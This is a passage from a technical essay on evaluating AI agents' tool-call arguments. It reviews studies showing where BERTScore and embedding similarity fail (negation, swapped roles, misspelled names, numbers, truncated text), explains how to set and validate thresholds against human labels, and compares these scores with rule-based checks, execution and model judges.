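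*MedMeta* (2026) had language models write conclusions for medical meta-analyses, either from the correct studies or from versions with negated findings, and used BERTScore to compare each conclusion with the published one. The average F1 was between 0.835 and 0.855 with the correct studies and between 0.840 and 0.845 with the negated ones. In four of six model setups, the score was slightly higher with the negated findings. An agent that summarizes search results in a free-text parameter could therefore report the opposite of what it found and still get almost the same score.

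### Swapped roles

A text can also be wrong without containing a single wrong word. PAWS is a collection of sentence pairs made to test this. Its authors swapped words to produce pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", and labeled each pair as having the same meaning or not. Zhang and colleagues tested several metrics on 667 items from PAWS and on 5,000 from Quora Question Pairs, an ordinary collection of duplicate and merely related questions:

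| Metric | AUC, ordinary question pairs | AUC, PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.707 | 0.527 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.740 | 0.536 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.761 | 0.685 |
| BERTScore F1 with idf weighting | 0.777 | 0.693 |

BLEU and ROUGE-L fall almost to chance because they mainly count shared words and phrases. BERTScore does better because it embeds "Florida" differently after "from" than after "to". Still, its AUC of 0.685 means that it scores a pair with different meanings above a pair with the same meaning in 31% of comparisons. BERTScore is therefore too unreliable for deciding whether an agent booked the right flight.

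The error is easy to catch if the tool has separate parameters for origin and destination, as with the two bank accounts in the earlier example. It is harder to catch in free text. If the notes should say "Anna will send the figures to Ben", the version "Ben will send the figures to Anna" contains the same words but gives the job to the wrong person.

Newer encoders also struggle with such small edits. In *ExecRetrieval*, Kapoor and Khan (2026) used short Python functions, which resemble tool calls in that one swapped argument can make them wrong. Each of the 939 tasks had a plain-language description, a correct function and up to four wrong ones, each with a single edit, such as two swapped arguments or the wrong comparison. The researchers ran tests to confirm which functions worked, then compared each description's embedding with those of the functions.

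Gemini Embedding 2, the best of 23 embedding setups, ranked the correct function first among five versions in 33.1% of tasks, compared with about 20% by chance. At least one wrong function scored above the correct one in 66.8% of tasks with Gemini and 78.4% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B; chance would give about 80%. The type of edit made little difference.

This result comes from comparing a description with code, so it is more relevant to an evaluator who has no reference calls and wants to compare the agent's call directly with the user's request. Embedding similarity would be a poor way to do this, since it could hardly distinguish a call with the right arguments from one with two of them swapped. The result does not show how often a wrong call would pass when compared with a reference call, where an identical call always gets the top score.

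### Names and identifiers

In candidate C, the agent invites anna.schmitt@example.com instead of anna.schmidt@example.com. A similarity score rates these addresses as nearly the same because most of the tokens match, even though the calendar tool treats them as entirely different.

The size of the drop depends partly on how the tokenizer splits the name. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) measured how many tokens change after small errors in a text. Replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting a whole word changed 1.0 to 1.7. A new character can turn a familiar word into an unfamiliar one, which the tokenizer breaks into several unrelated pieces. One wrong letter can therefore lower the score more than its share of the text would suggest. The effect of replacing characters also varied much more between models than that of replacing words with synonyms.

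The score is still not a reliable check on identifiers. Suppose the correct email address has eight tokens, two of them from the surname. If both change and their best matches have a similarity of 0.7, recall is (6 + 2 × 0.7) / 8 = 0.93. Even if the whole name is wrong, a colleague's address still shares "@example.com", which may be half of the tokens or more. The score is even less reliable for random IDs, because an ID such as "evt_8f3a91" has no meaning for an encoder to represent. Its similarity to another ID mostly reflects which character sequences the tokenizer keeps together.

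There seems to be no published test of BERTScore or STS on email addresses or record IDs in tool calls. The closest evidence comes from privacy research. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) describes attacks that try to reconstruct a text from its embedding. For ordinary prose, the reconstructions had a BERTScore F1 between 87.4 and 97.9 out of 100. But the most successful attack, on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, recovered only 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions exactly. The researchers warn that BERTScore does not measure whether names, numbers or personal details survived.

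A reconstruction that scores 95 might be good enough for a note to a colleague, but for an address or an order number, the difference that lost the other 5 points could be the only part that matters.

### Missing and copied text

Candidate E omits the notes, which a simple rule for missing parameters can catch. A message that breaks off or contains far too much is harder to catch.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, inserted 18 types of errors into translations, news summaries and other texts. A metric passed a test if its average score fell steadily as they added more errors. BERTScore passed most of the tests, including the ones for negated sentences and switched names. Even a tiny drop in the average was enough to pass, so the negation result does not contradict the other evidence on negation.

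BERTScore did not penalise news summaries when the researchers cut off their endings. Recall fell as expected, but precision rose enough that F1 did not fall. The researchers suspect that summaries of the same article tend to agree more at the beginning than at the end, so cutting the end removes the words with the weakest matches. BERTScore did detect missing text in single-sentence translations, which were nearly identical to their references. It would therefore probably detect missing text in a short note that closely follows the reference, but not in a long email or report.

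Recall has the opposite weakness, since it can reward extra text. When He and colleagues submitted the entire news article as its own summary, BERTScore recall rose from 0.266 to 0.332, although F1 fell from 0.223 to 0.065. An agent could similarly paste the user's whole request into the notes. Anna would then receive the instruction to schedule a meeting with her, but recall would be high because the request mentions the revised Q4 figures. He and colleagues recommend reporting precision, recall and F1 together, or giving recall more weight in F1. For tool calls, reporting all three is better, because giving recall more weight would favor copied text.

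### Correct calls that score low

Candidate A has the right meaning and should pass, but whether it does depends on how similar the encoder's embeddings are for "revised" and "updated", "Q4" and "fourth-quarter", and "figures" and "numbers". Embeddings handle such synonyms much better than word overlap does, but the translations ranked 446th and 525th in the BERTScore paper show that a complete rewording can still score poorly.

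Equivalent quantities are a more basic problem. A height of 5 feet 11 inches is 1.80 meters, but recognizing this takes a calculation, and BERTScore only compares tokens. The same applies to "90 minutes" and "1.5 hours", or "8%" and "0.08". Deng and colleagues found that a number's format affects how well embedding models handle it. Accuracy was 62% for numbers such as 0.8, but no better than guessing for four-digit integers. Writing numbers as words helped most models slightly.

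Candidate F gives the start time as "14 Dec 2026, 2 pm", which shares little with 2026-12-14T14:00 apart from the day and year. BERTScore will therefore probably rank it below candidate B, which has the right format but the wrong day. F's low score is a mistake only if the tool can read its format, which similarity doesn't measure.

Embeddings are less sensitive to minor differences in spelling and layout. *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) tested how much an author's name contributes to a text's embedding. Changing capital letters, removing accents, using initials or writing the last name first typically changed this contribution by less than 12%. An embedding-based score should therefore rarely reject "Schmidt, Anna" when the expected value is "Anna Schmidt". However, it could also accept a password or case-sensitive ID that is wrong only in its capitalisation.

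A similarity score compares a call with the reference, so a call that does what the user wanted can still score low if the reference's writer didn't think of it. The user in the calendar example asked for a budget review but didn't specify a title. If the reference title is "Budget review", "Q4 figures with Anna" is also a good title, but it may fall below the threshold because the two share no words.

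A model judge can still penalise acceptable calls. The judge that Xu and colleagues use treats the reference as the only standard, so it fails a plausible call that differs from the reference in meaning. This makes the judgments more consistent, but the reference has to cover every acceptable answer. For parameters that the user left open, such as the title, it may be better to accept any reasonable value than to score its similarity to the annotator's choice.

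### Whether better training would fix the scores

These errors may come from the encoders rather than from the idea of comparing embeddings. Encoders mostly learn which texts are about the same thing, and one trained to detect differences in numbers or negation might give wrong calls a low score.

There is good evidence for this in the case of negation. In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) retrained two models on about 62,000 examples, most of which paired a sentence with either a negated version or a paraphrase. The training taught the models to score the paraphrase high and the negated version low. NegMPNet is the retrained version of all-mpnet-base-v2, the encoder from the STS code example. NegBLEURT is the retrained version of a small BLEURT model, a metric that learns from human ratings of translations.

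The researchers then inserted errors into translations and measured how strongly the scores fell. For scale, replacing the translation with an unrelated one gave 0.98 for the original encoder and 1.03 for NegMPNet.

| Inserted error | all-mpnet-base-v2 | NegMPNet | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Word replaced with its opposite | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
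| Name replaced | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Number replaced | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Misspelled word | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

BERTScore's sensitivity to negation was 0.21 on the same test. Retraining raised the effect of a negation on the encoder's score from about a seventh of the effect of an unrelated text to almost two thirds. The retrained encoder, NegMPNet, would therefore be much more likely than the original to rank candidate A above candidate D. The difference between the two BLEURT columns is harder to interpret because the researchers retrained a model other than BLEURT-20.

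The improvement didn't carry over to other errors in tool calls. A wrong number still barely changes NegMPNet's similarity scores, and a wrong name changes them less than before. The model also got worse at search tasks, where its average score fell from 43.1 to 36.1, although its classification scores improved.

Huang and colleagues' results seem to contradict the idea that retraining helps. They repeated their tests with FinBERT, a version of BERT further trained on 1.8 million financial documents, and found almost no difference. The nearest variant ranked above the farthest in 84% of the rule-based cases, up from 83%, and accuracy across sentences was 49%, up from 48%. Deng and colleagues also found that Fin-E5, an embedding model further trained on financial data, had no clear advantage over the model it came from.

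But these models were only trained on more text about finance. They were not specifically trained to separate two sentences that differ in one number, as NegMPNet was for negation. The PAWS results support this distinction. A BERT classifier trained on ordinary question pairs had an AUC of only 0.351 on the swapped sentences, worse than guessing. Adding swapped sentences to its training data raised this to 0.831. The finance results therefore show that more text from the right field is not enough, but they leave open whether training on pairs with wrong numbers would work.

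Such training might still not transfer to the evaluator's own data. Frias tried replacing the cosine with a model trained to detect contradictions between two texts. The model reached an AUC of 0.831 on the development set's instructions, but only 0.533 on instructions from a separate writing session. The second set was small (95% interval 0.36 to 0.71), but the result is a reason to test any retrained metric on calls that weren't used to choose it.

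For numbers, Huang and colleagues count a score as good if it falls steadily as the number moves further from the original. This makes sense for a revenue forecast, where 31% is a better answer than 60% if the truth is 30%, but less sense for most tool parameters. A metric that met this standard perfectly would give candidate B a very high score despite its wrong date, because 15 December is only one day from 14 December. Similarly, an account number that differs by 1 is no better than one that differs by a million, because it belongs to someone else.

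Huang and colleagues also suggest combining embeddings with a direct comparison of the numbers. That would suit tool calls better, because the evaluator could decide for each parameter whether a close value is acceptable. A search for hotels under 105 euros instead of 100 may still be useful, but a transfer of 105 euros instead of 100 is wrong.

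## Setting a threshold and checking it against human labels

An evaluator who scores the notes to Anna by similarity still has to decide which scores pass. Copying a threshold from another benchmark, such as ToolTalk's 0.9 or UniToolCall's 0.7, is risky because the same value can be strict with one encoder and lenient with another. It is safer to choose the threshold using calls that people have labeled correct or wrong, and then measure how often the pass/fail results disagree with those labels.

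### Why 0.8 has no fixed meaning

Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs from the STS Benchmark, a standard collection of pairs that people have rated for similarity. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher. The share of pairs with a cosine that high depended heavily on the encoder:

| Encoder | Rank correlation with human ratings | Pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 (%) | Share of these that people rated at least 0.8 (%) |
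|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.813 | 17.5 | 73.4 |
| paraphrase-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.861 | 26.1 | 67.2 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.819 | 26.9 | 63.9 |
| bge-base | 0.859 | 41.8 | 52.3 |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 82.6 | 29.6 |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5 | 29.0 |

The encoders rank the pairs about equally well, and e5-base ranks them best. But among pairs with a cosine near 0.8, the average human rating was only about 0.2 for e5-base and gte-base, and 0.70 to 0.76 for the first three encoders in the table. Tacheny attributes this to training, which crowds each encoder's embeddings into a different narrow region, so even unrelated texts can have a high cosine.

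Tool descriptions show the same effect. *DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared all 325 pairs of descriptions from 26 disaster-response tools. Only 0.6% of the pairs scored above 0.80 with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, compared with 92.9% with E5-small, which scored no pair below 0.77. For example, the descriptions of a tool that detects objects in fog and one that detects them in low light scored 0.783 with MiniLM and 0.952 with E5-small. Every pair describes two different tools, so an evaluator who treated scores above 0.80 as "the same tool" would make two mistakes with MiniLM and about 302 with E5-small.

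Switching encoders therefore requires a new threshold, and some verdicts will change even then. In *G-IdiomAlign*, a 2026 benchmark for matching idioms across languages, two encoders ranked 18,785 pairs similarly (rank correlation 0.784), but the same threshold kept very different numbers of pairs. Tacheny found that when two encoders ranked the same two sentence pairs by similarity, the order was reversed in 8% to 15% of comparisons, which no threshold can correct.

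What a score means also depends on the kind of text. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković et al., 2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.82 between MiniLM similarity and human ratings on the STS Benchmark. Pairs with a cosine between 0.6 and 0.7 had a median rating of 0.60, the rating for sentences that are roughly equivalent but differ in important information. In a tool call, such a difference is usually an error. In the paper's simulated web forum, separate contributions to one argument scored 0.72 to 0.73 because they shared words such as "government" and "taxes". On the benchmark's scale, those scores would indicate more than rough equivalence.

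BERTScore also depends on which model layer the embeddings come from. Tacheny cites earlier research showing that embeddings in the upper layers of models such as BERT become more alike, even for unrelated items. Rescaling with a baseline makes the range easier to read, but it doesn't show which scores belong to correct values. In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), which tests metrics on simplified legal sentences, BERTScore was higher than the human rating in 82% of cases.

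To correct for this, Tacheny fits a rising curve that converts each encoder's cosine into the human rating it usually corresponds to. After this calibration, people agreed with 79% to 86% of the pairs accepted at 0.8 with every encoder. However, the converted values were too low on two datasets whose raters had different instructions. A rising curve also never reverses the order of two pairs, so it cannot move candidate D, which tells Anna not to bring the figures, below the correctly reworded candidate A. For pass-or-fail decisions, choosing a raw threshold on labeled calls works just as well and takes one fewer step.

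### Labeling a sample of calls

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Sample real calls from the agents under evaluation.
2. Have people label each text value as correct or wrong, without seeing its score.
3. Add near misses, which are correct values with one deliberate error.
4. Compute the similarity score of every value.
5. For each possible threshold, count the false accepts and false rejects.
6. Choose a threshold for each type of field according to the cost of each error.
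7. Measure both error rates on calls that played no part in the choice.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) is a good example of how to check against human labels, though it checked a model judge and not a similarity score. Three experts independently labeled 100 agent runs as pass or fail. They had the same information as the judge but did not see its verdicts.

People who label parameter values should see the user's request as well as the reference call, because the reference can be wrong. Xu and colleagues had three people review 250 of their benchmark's reference calls, and the reviewers accepted the arguments in 96.4% to 98.0% of them. A labeler who only compares the agent's value with the reference would miss the errors in the rest.

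At least two people should label each value, since parameters are harder to judge than tool choices. In a second review, Xu and colleagues had reviewers check the errors a model judge had identified. They confirmed every missed or unnecessary call, but only 88% to 93% of the parameter errors it identified. Disagreements between labelers often reveal a missing rule, such as whether a note may leave out a greeting.

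Agreement between labelers is usually reported as kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Raw percentage agreement can be misleading when almost all labels are the same. When reviewers checked the labels for whether a call was needed, each accepted at least 99% of the reference labels, but kappa was only 0.40 because so few labels were negative.

The near misses are necessary because a good agent makes few errors. If 95% of its values are correct, a random sample of 100 contains only about five wrong ones. The evaluator can create more by changing a number, adding "not", swapping two names or deleting a detail. It also helps to add correct values worded very differently from the reference, since a sample full of near-copies would make false rejects look rare. After these additions, the share of wrong values in the sample no longer reflects how often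 the agent errs, so the evaluator should separately calculate the share of correct values rejected and the share of wrong values accepted. The evaluator should also report results for real and invented errors separately, because one kind may be easier to detect.

The same sample can help choose an encoder. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compared three encoders on examples from medical reports, including pairs of medical terms with different meanings, and chose one adapted to medicine.

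### Choosing the threshold

Suppose 100 labeled notes contain 80 correct and 20 wrong ones, and three thresholds give these invented results:

| Threshold | Correct notes rejected (of 80) | Wrong notes accepted (of 20) | Total cost if both errors cost 1 | Total cost if a false accept costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3 | 16 | 19 | 83 |
| 0.80 | 8 | 9 | 17 | 53 |
| 0.90 | 30 | 2 | 32 | 40 |

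If both errors are equally bad, a threshold of 0.80 is best. If accepting a wrong note is five times as bad as rejecting a correct one, 0.90 is better, even though it rejects over a third of the correct notes. That weighting may be reasonable for messages to clients. For event titles, where a poor choice does little harm, the evaluator might accept more errors to avoid penalizing good titles. If the sample contains extra near misses, the evaluator should convert the counts to rates and weight them by how often the agent is right and wrong before comparing thresholds.

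Plotting the two error rates against each other for every threshold gives a curve that shows whether any threshold is good enough. The curve also allows a fair comparison between encoders, because it doesn't depend on the range of their scores. The encoder whose curve lies closer to zero on both axes separates correct and wrong values better.

Sometimes even the best threshold is poor. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) used hand-labeled data to choose a threshold for an encoder from Google's Gemini family. The best one, 0.89, had an F1 of only 0.72. A threshold would get that score if, for example, 28% of the texts it accepted were wrong and it rejected 28% of the correct ones. One wrong extraction changed the central idea of a hypothesis and added new ideas, yet its cosine similarity was 0.875, just below the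 threshold.

The evaluator should test the threshold on calls that weren't used to choose it, because the threshold partly fits chance features of the original sample. The data should be split by task, so that two agents' notes for the same meeting don't end up in both the set used to choose the threshold and the test set.

### A correct average can hide wrong verdicts

In the example, a threshold of 0.80 passes 72 of the 80 correct notes and 9 of the 20 wrong ones. The measured pass rate is 81%, close to the true 80%, because the nine false accepts and eight false rejects nearly cancel out. But 17 of the 100 verdicts are wrong, since the threshold accepts 45% of the wrong notes and rejects 10% of the correct ones.

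These errors would not cancel out for a better or worse agent. If the error rates stay the same, an agent that writes 95% of its notes correctly gets a measured pass rate of 88%, and one that writes 50% correctly gets 68%. The metric therefore reduces the 45-point gap between the two agents to 20 points.

If the error rates are known, the evaluator can correct for this. With *m* for the measured pass rate, *a* for the share of wrong values accepted and *r* for the share of correct values rejected, the true share of correct values is

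$$p = \frac{m - a}{1 - a - r}$$

In the example, this gives (0.81 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45 − 0.10) = 0.80. The correction assumes that the error rates are the same for every agent, which may not hold because one agent's mistakes may be subtle and another's obvious. The correction also improves only the average, so a developer who wants to know whether one particular note was right, or who uses the verdicts to train an agent, still gets 17 wrong verdicts in 100.

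Translation research shows the same difference between averages and individual cases. For German to English, BERTScore put about 22% of pairs of single segments in the wrong order, but when Zhang and colleagues averaged its F1 for each of 16 translation systems, the correlation with human judgments was 0.999. Averages can also correlate poorly with human judgments when there are few systems to compare. For Turkish to English, with only five systems, the correlation was 0.499.

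A mean score and a pass rate can even rank two agents differently. Suppose two agents each write four notes:

| Agent | Scores | Mean | Pass rate at 0.80 | Pass rate at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.81, 0.82, 0.82, 0.83 | 0.82 | 100% | 0% |
| Y | 0.62, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.89 | 75% | 75% |

Y has the higher mean because three of its notes are nearly identical to the references. X has the higher pass rate at a threshold of 0.80 because a score just above the threshold counts the same as a near-perfect one. A slightly higher threshold would give Y the higher pass rate. We can't tell from the scores alone which agent is better, since X may have reworded every note correctly or made a small error in each. Having people label the notes that score near the threshold would settle the question.

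### Confidence intervals and what to report

The 45% in the example rests on only 20 wrong notes. The Wilson interval is a suitable confidence interval for a share *p̂* of *n* independent values:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With *z* = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong notes that the threshold accepts runs from 26% to 66%. Putting these limits into the correction formula gives a true share of correct notes between 63% and 86%. If there were 200 wrong notes and the threshold accepted 90 of them, the interval would narrow to between 38% and 52%.

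Values from the same task are not independent, because a confusing request can cause several errors. A bootstrap accounts for this by drawing whole tasks at random, with repeats allowed, until the new sample has as many tasks as the original. The evaluator calculates the pass rate for each of several thousand samples and reports the range of the middle 95% of those rates. To compare two agents, it is best to use the same drawn tasks for both and report the interval for the difference in pass rate.

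Agents also vary from run to run. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the arguments in two runs of the same task had an average overlap of only 0.69. An evaluator with several complete runs can calculate the interval for their mean as

$$\bar x \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the runs and *t* is 2.26 for ten runs. If the pass rates of ten runs have a mean of 81% and a standard deviation of 3 points, the interval is 81% ± 2.1 points. It covers only the variation between runs on these tasks and says nothing about how the agent would do on others.

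Other researchers need the following details to reproduce a score:

- **Text:** which fields were scored, whether keys were included, and how missing values and formatting were handled.
- **Encoder:** its exact name and version, the pooling method, and any required prefix. For example, Tacheny puts "query:" before each text for e5-base.
- **BERTScore settings:** the layer, idf weighting, rescaling baseline, and whether the result is precision, recall or F1.
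- **Software:** the versions of the metric and model libraries.
- **Threshold:** its value for each field, the number of labeled correct and wrong values, and both error rates on new calls.
- **Sample:** the number of tasks and runs, with confidence intervals.

Adding tasks to a test set changes the idf weights, so the evaluator has to recalculate the older agents' scores. Publishing the individual scores lets readers apply a different threshold.

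### Agreement with human labels and task success

No published study seems to compare BERTScore or STS on tool-call parameters with human labels. The closest test of BERTScore concerns what an agent reads before acting. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) edited 100 observations by removing either the item the agent needed for its decision or an irrelevant one. BERTScore and other text metrics gave the higher score to the version without the needed item. A tool output may therefore get a high similarity score even if it no longer contains what the agent needs.

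In *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared text similarity with success on customer-support tasks. They tested four small models before and after training them on example conversations. They used ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, to measure how closely the replies matched the references. A model judge also assessed the replies, and a script checked the tool calls for exact matches.

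| Model | ROUGE-1, before → after | Replies judged successful (%), before → after | Exact tool calls (%), before → after | Workflows completed after training (of 77) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 30.6 → 49.8 | 32.4 → 61.4 | 3.6 → 13.9 | 3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 12.9 → 50.5 | 41.8 → 64.4 | 5.4 → 18.1 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 25.6 → 46.9 | 24.7 → 50.8 | 3.0 → 0.0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 30.0 → 49.4 | 33.8 → 56.9 | 1.8 → 1.8 | 0 |

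After training, ROUGE-1 rose by 24.4 points on average, but the models still failed nearly all the workflows that required tools, and Gemma 3 4B lost the few exact calls it had made before. ROUGE-1 didn't reliably indicate whether replies succeeded either. Before training, Qwen3 14B had the lowest ROUGE-1 but the highest share of successful replies. The workflow test accepted only the exact reference call, so it may have failed valid alternatives. ROUGE-1 also measured word overlap in replies, so these results don't show how well an embedding score on arguments would predict success.

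Two studies compared arguments with task success, though neither tested embedding similarity. In *TerraBench* (2026), where agents answer questions about Earth-system data, the score for the final numeric answer had a correlation of only 0.193 with argument accuracy and 0.359 with choosing the right tools.

Yagubyan found no significant link between success and how consistent the arguments were across runs (r = 0.12), though using the same sequence of tools did predict success (r = 0.32). The comparison counted any difference in wording as an inconsistency, so many of the differences were probably harmless. But the test of success checked only key arguments, such as an email's recipient or an event's date, so an agent could send the right person the wrong message and still pass. The weak correlation is therefore not good evidence that differences in free text are harmless.

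## When to use exact matching, execution or a model judge instead

Even with a carefully tested threshold, a similarity score can't detect a wrong date, so an evaluator has to decide whether to use one at all. Hamel Husain, a machine learning engineer who teaches a course on evaluating LLM applications, argues in a 2025 FAQ answer on hamel.dev, *Q*, that generic metrics such as BERTScore, ROUGE and cosine similarity are of no use for most AI applications.

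Husain recommends error analysis instead. The developer reads a sample of the agent's outputs, notes what went wrong and groups similar mistakes. They then write a pass/fail check for each important group, using either a few lines of code or a prompt for a model judge. For example, an assistant for estate agents might make two mistakes that a similarity score would miss. It might suggest viewings that aren't available, which code can check, or confuse one type of client with another, which needs a model judge.

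This advice comes from experience, not measurements, but the evidence on changed numbers and negated instructions is consistent with it. Suppose a developer reads 50 failed calendar calls and finds that most have the wrong day because the agent misunderstands "next Monday". A check on the start time would track that problem, while an average BERTScore of 0.93 would hide it.

On hamel.dev, Husain makes an exception for search and recommendation, and for measuring how varied a set of outputs is. Similarity scores also have more general advantages. They need little computing power, since a small encoder can score thousands of notes on an ordinary computer. The same text, encoder and software give the same score, whereas a model judge's verdict can change between runs and its provider may retire the model. Paraphrases can still score well, and nobody has to write a prompt.

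Some of these advantages are smaller than they look. A similarity score needs a threshold instead of a prompt, and choosing the threshold requires labeled calls, just as testing a judge does. A repeatable score also makes the same mistakes every time, so it would always pass candidate D, which tells Anna not to bring the figures. The low cost and the tolerance for paraphrase are still real advantages. They matter most for text where an error does little harm, and for sorting many notes before a person or a judge reads some of them. Husain's objection therefore applies most strongly to one score for a whole output, and less to a score for a single text field with a tested threshold.

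### Checks that follow fixed rules

A script can check that the tool exists, validate the call against the schema, convert the values to a standard form and compare them with the reference. It needs almost no compute, gives the same result every time and shows which check the call failed.

Schema validation alone can't show that a tool call is correct. *VoiceAgentBench*, which tests agents on spoken requests, builds a validator for each tool with Pydantic, a Python library that rejects missing fields, wrong data types and unexpected parameters. The best system combined a speech recognizer with Llama 3.3 70B. On English requests, an average of 81.4% of its calls fit the schema but only 60.6% had the right values, so about a quarter of the calls that fit the schema were wrong.

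A tool call can fit the schema and run without an error but still return irrelevant results. Xu and colleagues built their benchmark with a pipeline that checked the schema, the content of the call and its result. When they removed the content check, such calls raised the false positive rate from 0% to 78%.

Garimella, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *RGFC*, show how far fixed rules can go without a reference call. Their evaluator has three stages and stops at the first failure:

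1. The tool's name must appear in the list that the model received.
2. The call must contain every required parameter and none that the schema lacks.
3. The user's request must support each value. A string has to appear in the request, ignoring case, and a number has to match a number there. Every item in a list needs this support.

Stopping at the first failure shows where a call went wrong. The researchers gave six small models lists of 5 to 3,000 tools. On the tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used set of tool-calling tests, the share of calls that passed all three stages fell from 62.6% with short lists to 9.1% with long ones, and more of the failures happened at the earlier stages. An average similarity score might also have fallen, but it would not have shown that the models were having trouble naming a tool from the list.

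The rules can accept wrong calls and reject correct ones. A call to the wrong tool passes the first stage if that tool is on the list. The third stage can reject correct values because it compares words rather than meanings. In the calendar example, the user asked for a "one-hour" review, so the agent has to write 60. That number isn't in the request, so the reference call itself would probably fail.

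Models can also get better at satisfying the rules without getting much closer to the right call. In another test, Garimella and colleagues let the models retry up to 15 times, with no feedback except that the previous attempt had failed. The average pass rate rose from 43.8% to 58.6%, but F1 against the reference calls rose only from 0.511 to 0.540. The retries also used about ten times as many tokens. A pass rate from checks like these measures how many calls are well formed and plausible, so evaluators should not report it as accuracy.

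If a reference call exists, the script can compare each value with the reference value instead of searching the request for it, which solves the problem with the 60 minutes. But the evaluator still has to write a suitable rule for each parameter, and no practical set of rules covers every way to word a message.

### Running the calls and comparing what changed

For tools that change something, the evaluator can check a call's effect instead of its wording. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this in a framework that runs seven agent benchmarks under the same conditions. The agent works on an isolated copy of the task's data. The framework replays the reference calls from the same starting point and compares the two final states.

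Executing the calls settles some questions that comparing the calls themselves leaves open. Candidate F writes the start time as "14 Dec 2026, 2 pm". If the calendar tool can read that, F creates the same event as the reference and passes, so nobody has to guess which formats the tool accepts. Comparing the resulting calendars also catches unwanted actions, such as an extra booking on the wrong day, which the output matching in T1-Bench would miss.

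But free text is still a problem when comparing states. The framework's configuration template describes the method as a hash comparison. A hash is a short code computed from the data, and practically any change to the data produces a different code. Candidate A's reworded note is stored in the event, so A would fail, just as it does under exact match. New event IDs and creation times would also change the hash unless the evaluator removes them first. It is better to compare the stored events field by field, with the same rules as for a call's parameters.

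Execution also has side effects. Every test of create_event on a real calendar would send Anna an invitation, and every test of a payment tool would move money. The evaluator therefore needs a safe copy of the service, which can take a lot of work to build. Zhu and colleagues gave each database task its own local database, and for one benchmark they replaced the original database server with a simpler one. For tasks about research ideas, they collected 2,598 papers so that agents could search offline. A company testing only its own calendar tool needs much less, perhaps a test account that sends no email.

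Tools that read live data can make a good agent fail. One task asks for the richest billionaire, as of April 2025, from the country that produces the world's most expensive tea. With saved web pages, the agent correctly answered Zhang Yiming. With live search, it answered Zhong Shanshan because of an outdated snippet. When it had to open the pages itself, it couldn't access several Forbes pages and named a third person. The final score would count both live runs as the agent's errors.

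An execution score also depends on the prompts, tools and software used with the model. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, the published success rates were 61.2% for GPT-4o and 20.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the shared framework, GPT-3.5 Turbo did better, with 55.7% to GPT-4o's 28.7%.

### Model judges and their instructions

A model judge can assess whether a reworded note is still the same request. It can also make mistakes, and how many depends partly on how much the evaluator leaves to its judgment.

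Xu and colleagues give their judge, GPT-5.2, relatively little to decide. They first match tool names exactly and set aside pairs in which either call has no arguments. For each remaining pair, they give the judge the user's request, the agent's call and a human-verified reference call. The judge returns a yes-or-no verdict with a short reason. It may accept aliases, other formats and equivalent numbers, but must be strict about time, so a range of dates does not match a single date. It may use the request to interpret the reference, but not to add requirements.

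Three reviewers checked 300 of its verdicts and agreed with 94.3% to 97.0% of them. For the 200 verdicts about arguments, they agreed with 91.5% to 95.5%. They disagreed with 1% to 5% of the passes and 7% to 12% of the parameter errors.

The judge's error rates limit how closely two agents can be compared. On requests that needed a call, the judge passed 67.6% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers and found parameter errors in 18.5%. At the error rates the reviewers found, it wrongly passed between 0.7% and 3.4% of all Claude's answers to these requests and wrongly failed between 1.3% and 2.2%. Claude led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 2.6 percentage points, about the same size as these errors, although the errors probably affect both models in similar ways.

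The judge in *VoiceAgentBench*, GPT-4o-mini, has more freedom. Its prompt describes the reference call as "for guidance only" and tells it to pass a call if all the values are "sensible". On about 400 responses, it agreed with the majority of human annotators 92.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80. The two annotators agreed with each other 96.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.91.

A good argument for this freedom is that references can be wrong. When annotators checked 507 of the benchmark's reference calls, they found problems in 11. Some gave Chennai when a more precise answer was Velachery, a neighborhood of the city. A judge that treats the reference as guidance can accept an agent's "Velachery", while one that treats it as the only standard may reject it. The risk is that "sensible" also covers values the user didn't ask for, such as a 30-minute budget review when the user wanted an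 hour.

Zhu and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each type of task. The table compares the two judges above with their prompt for one BFCL category, in which the agent makes several calls at once:

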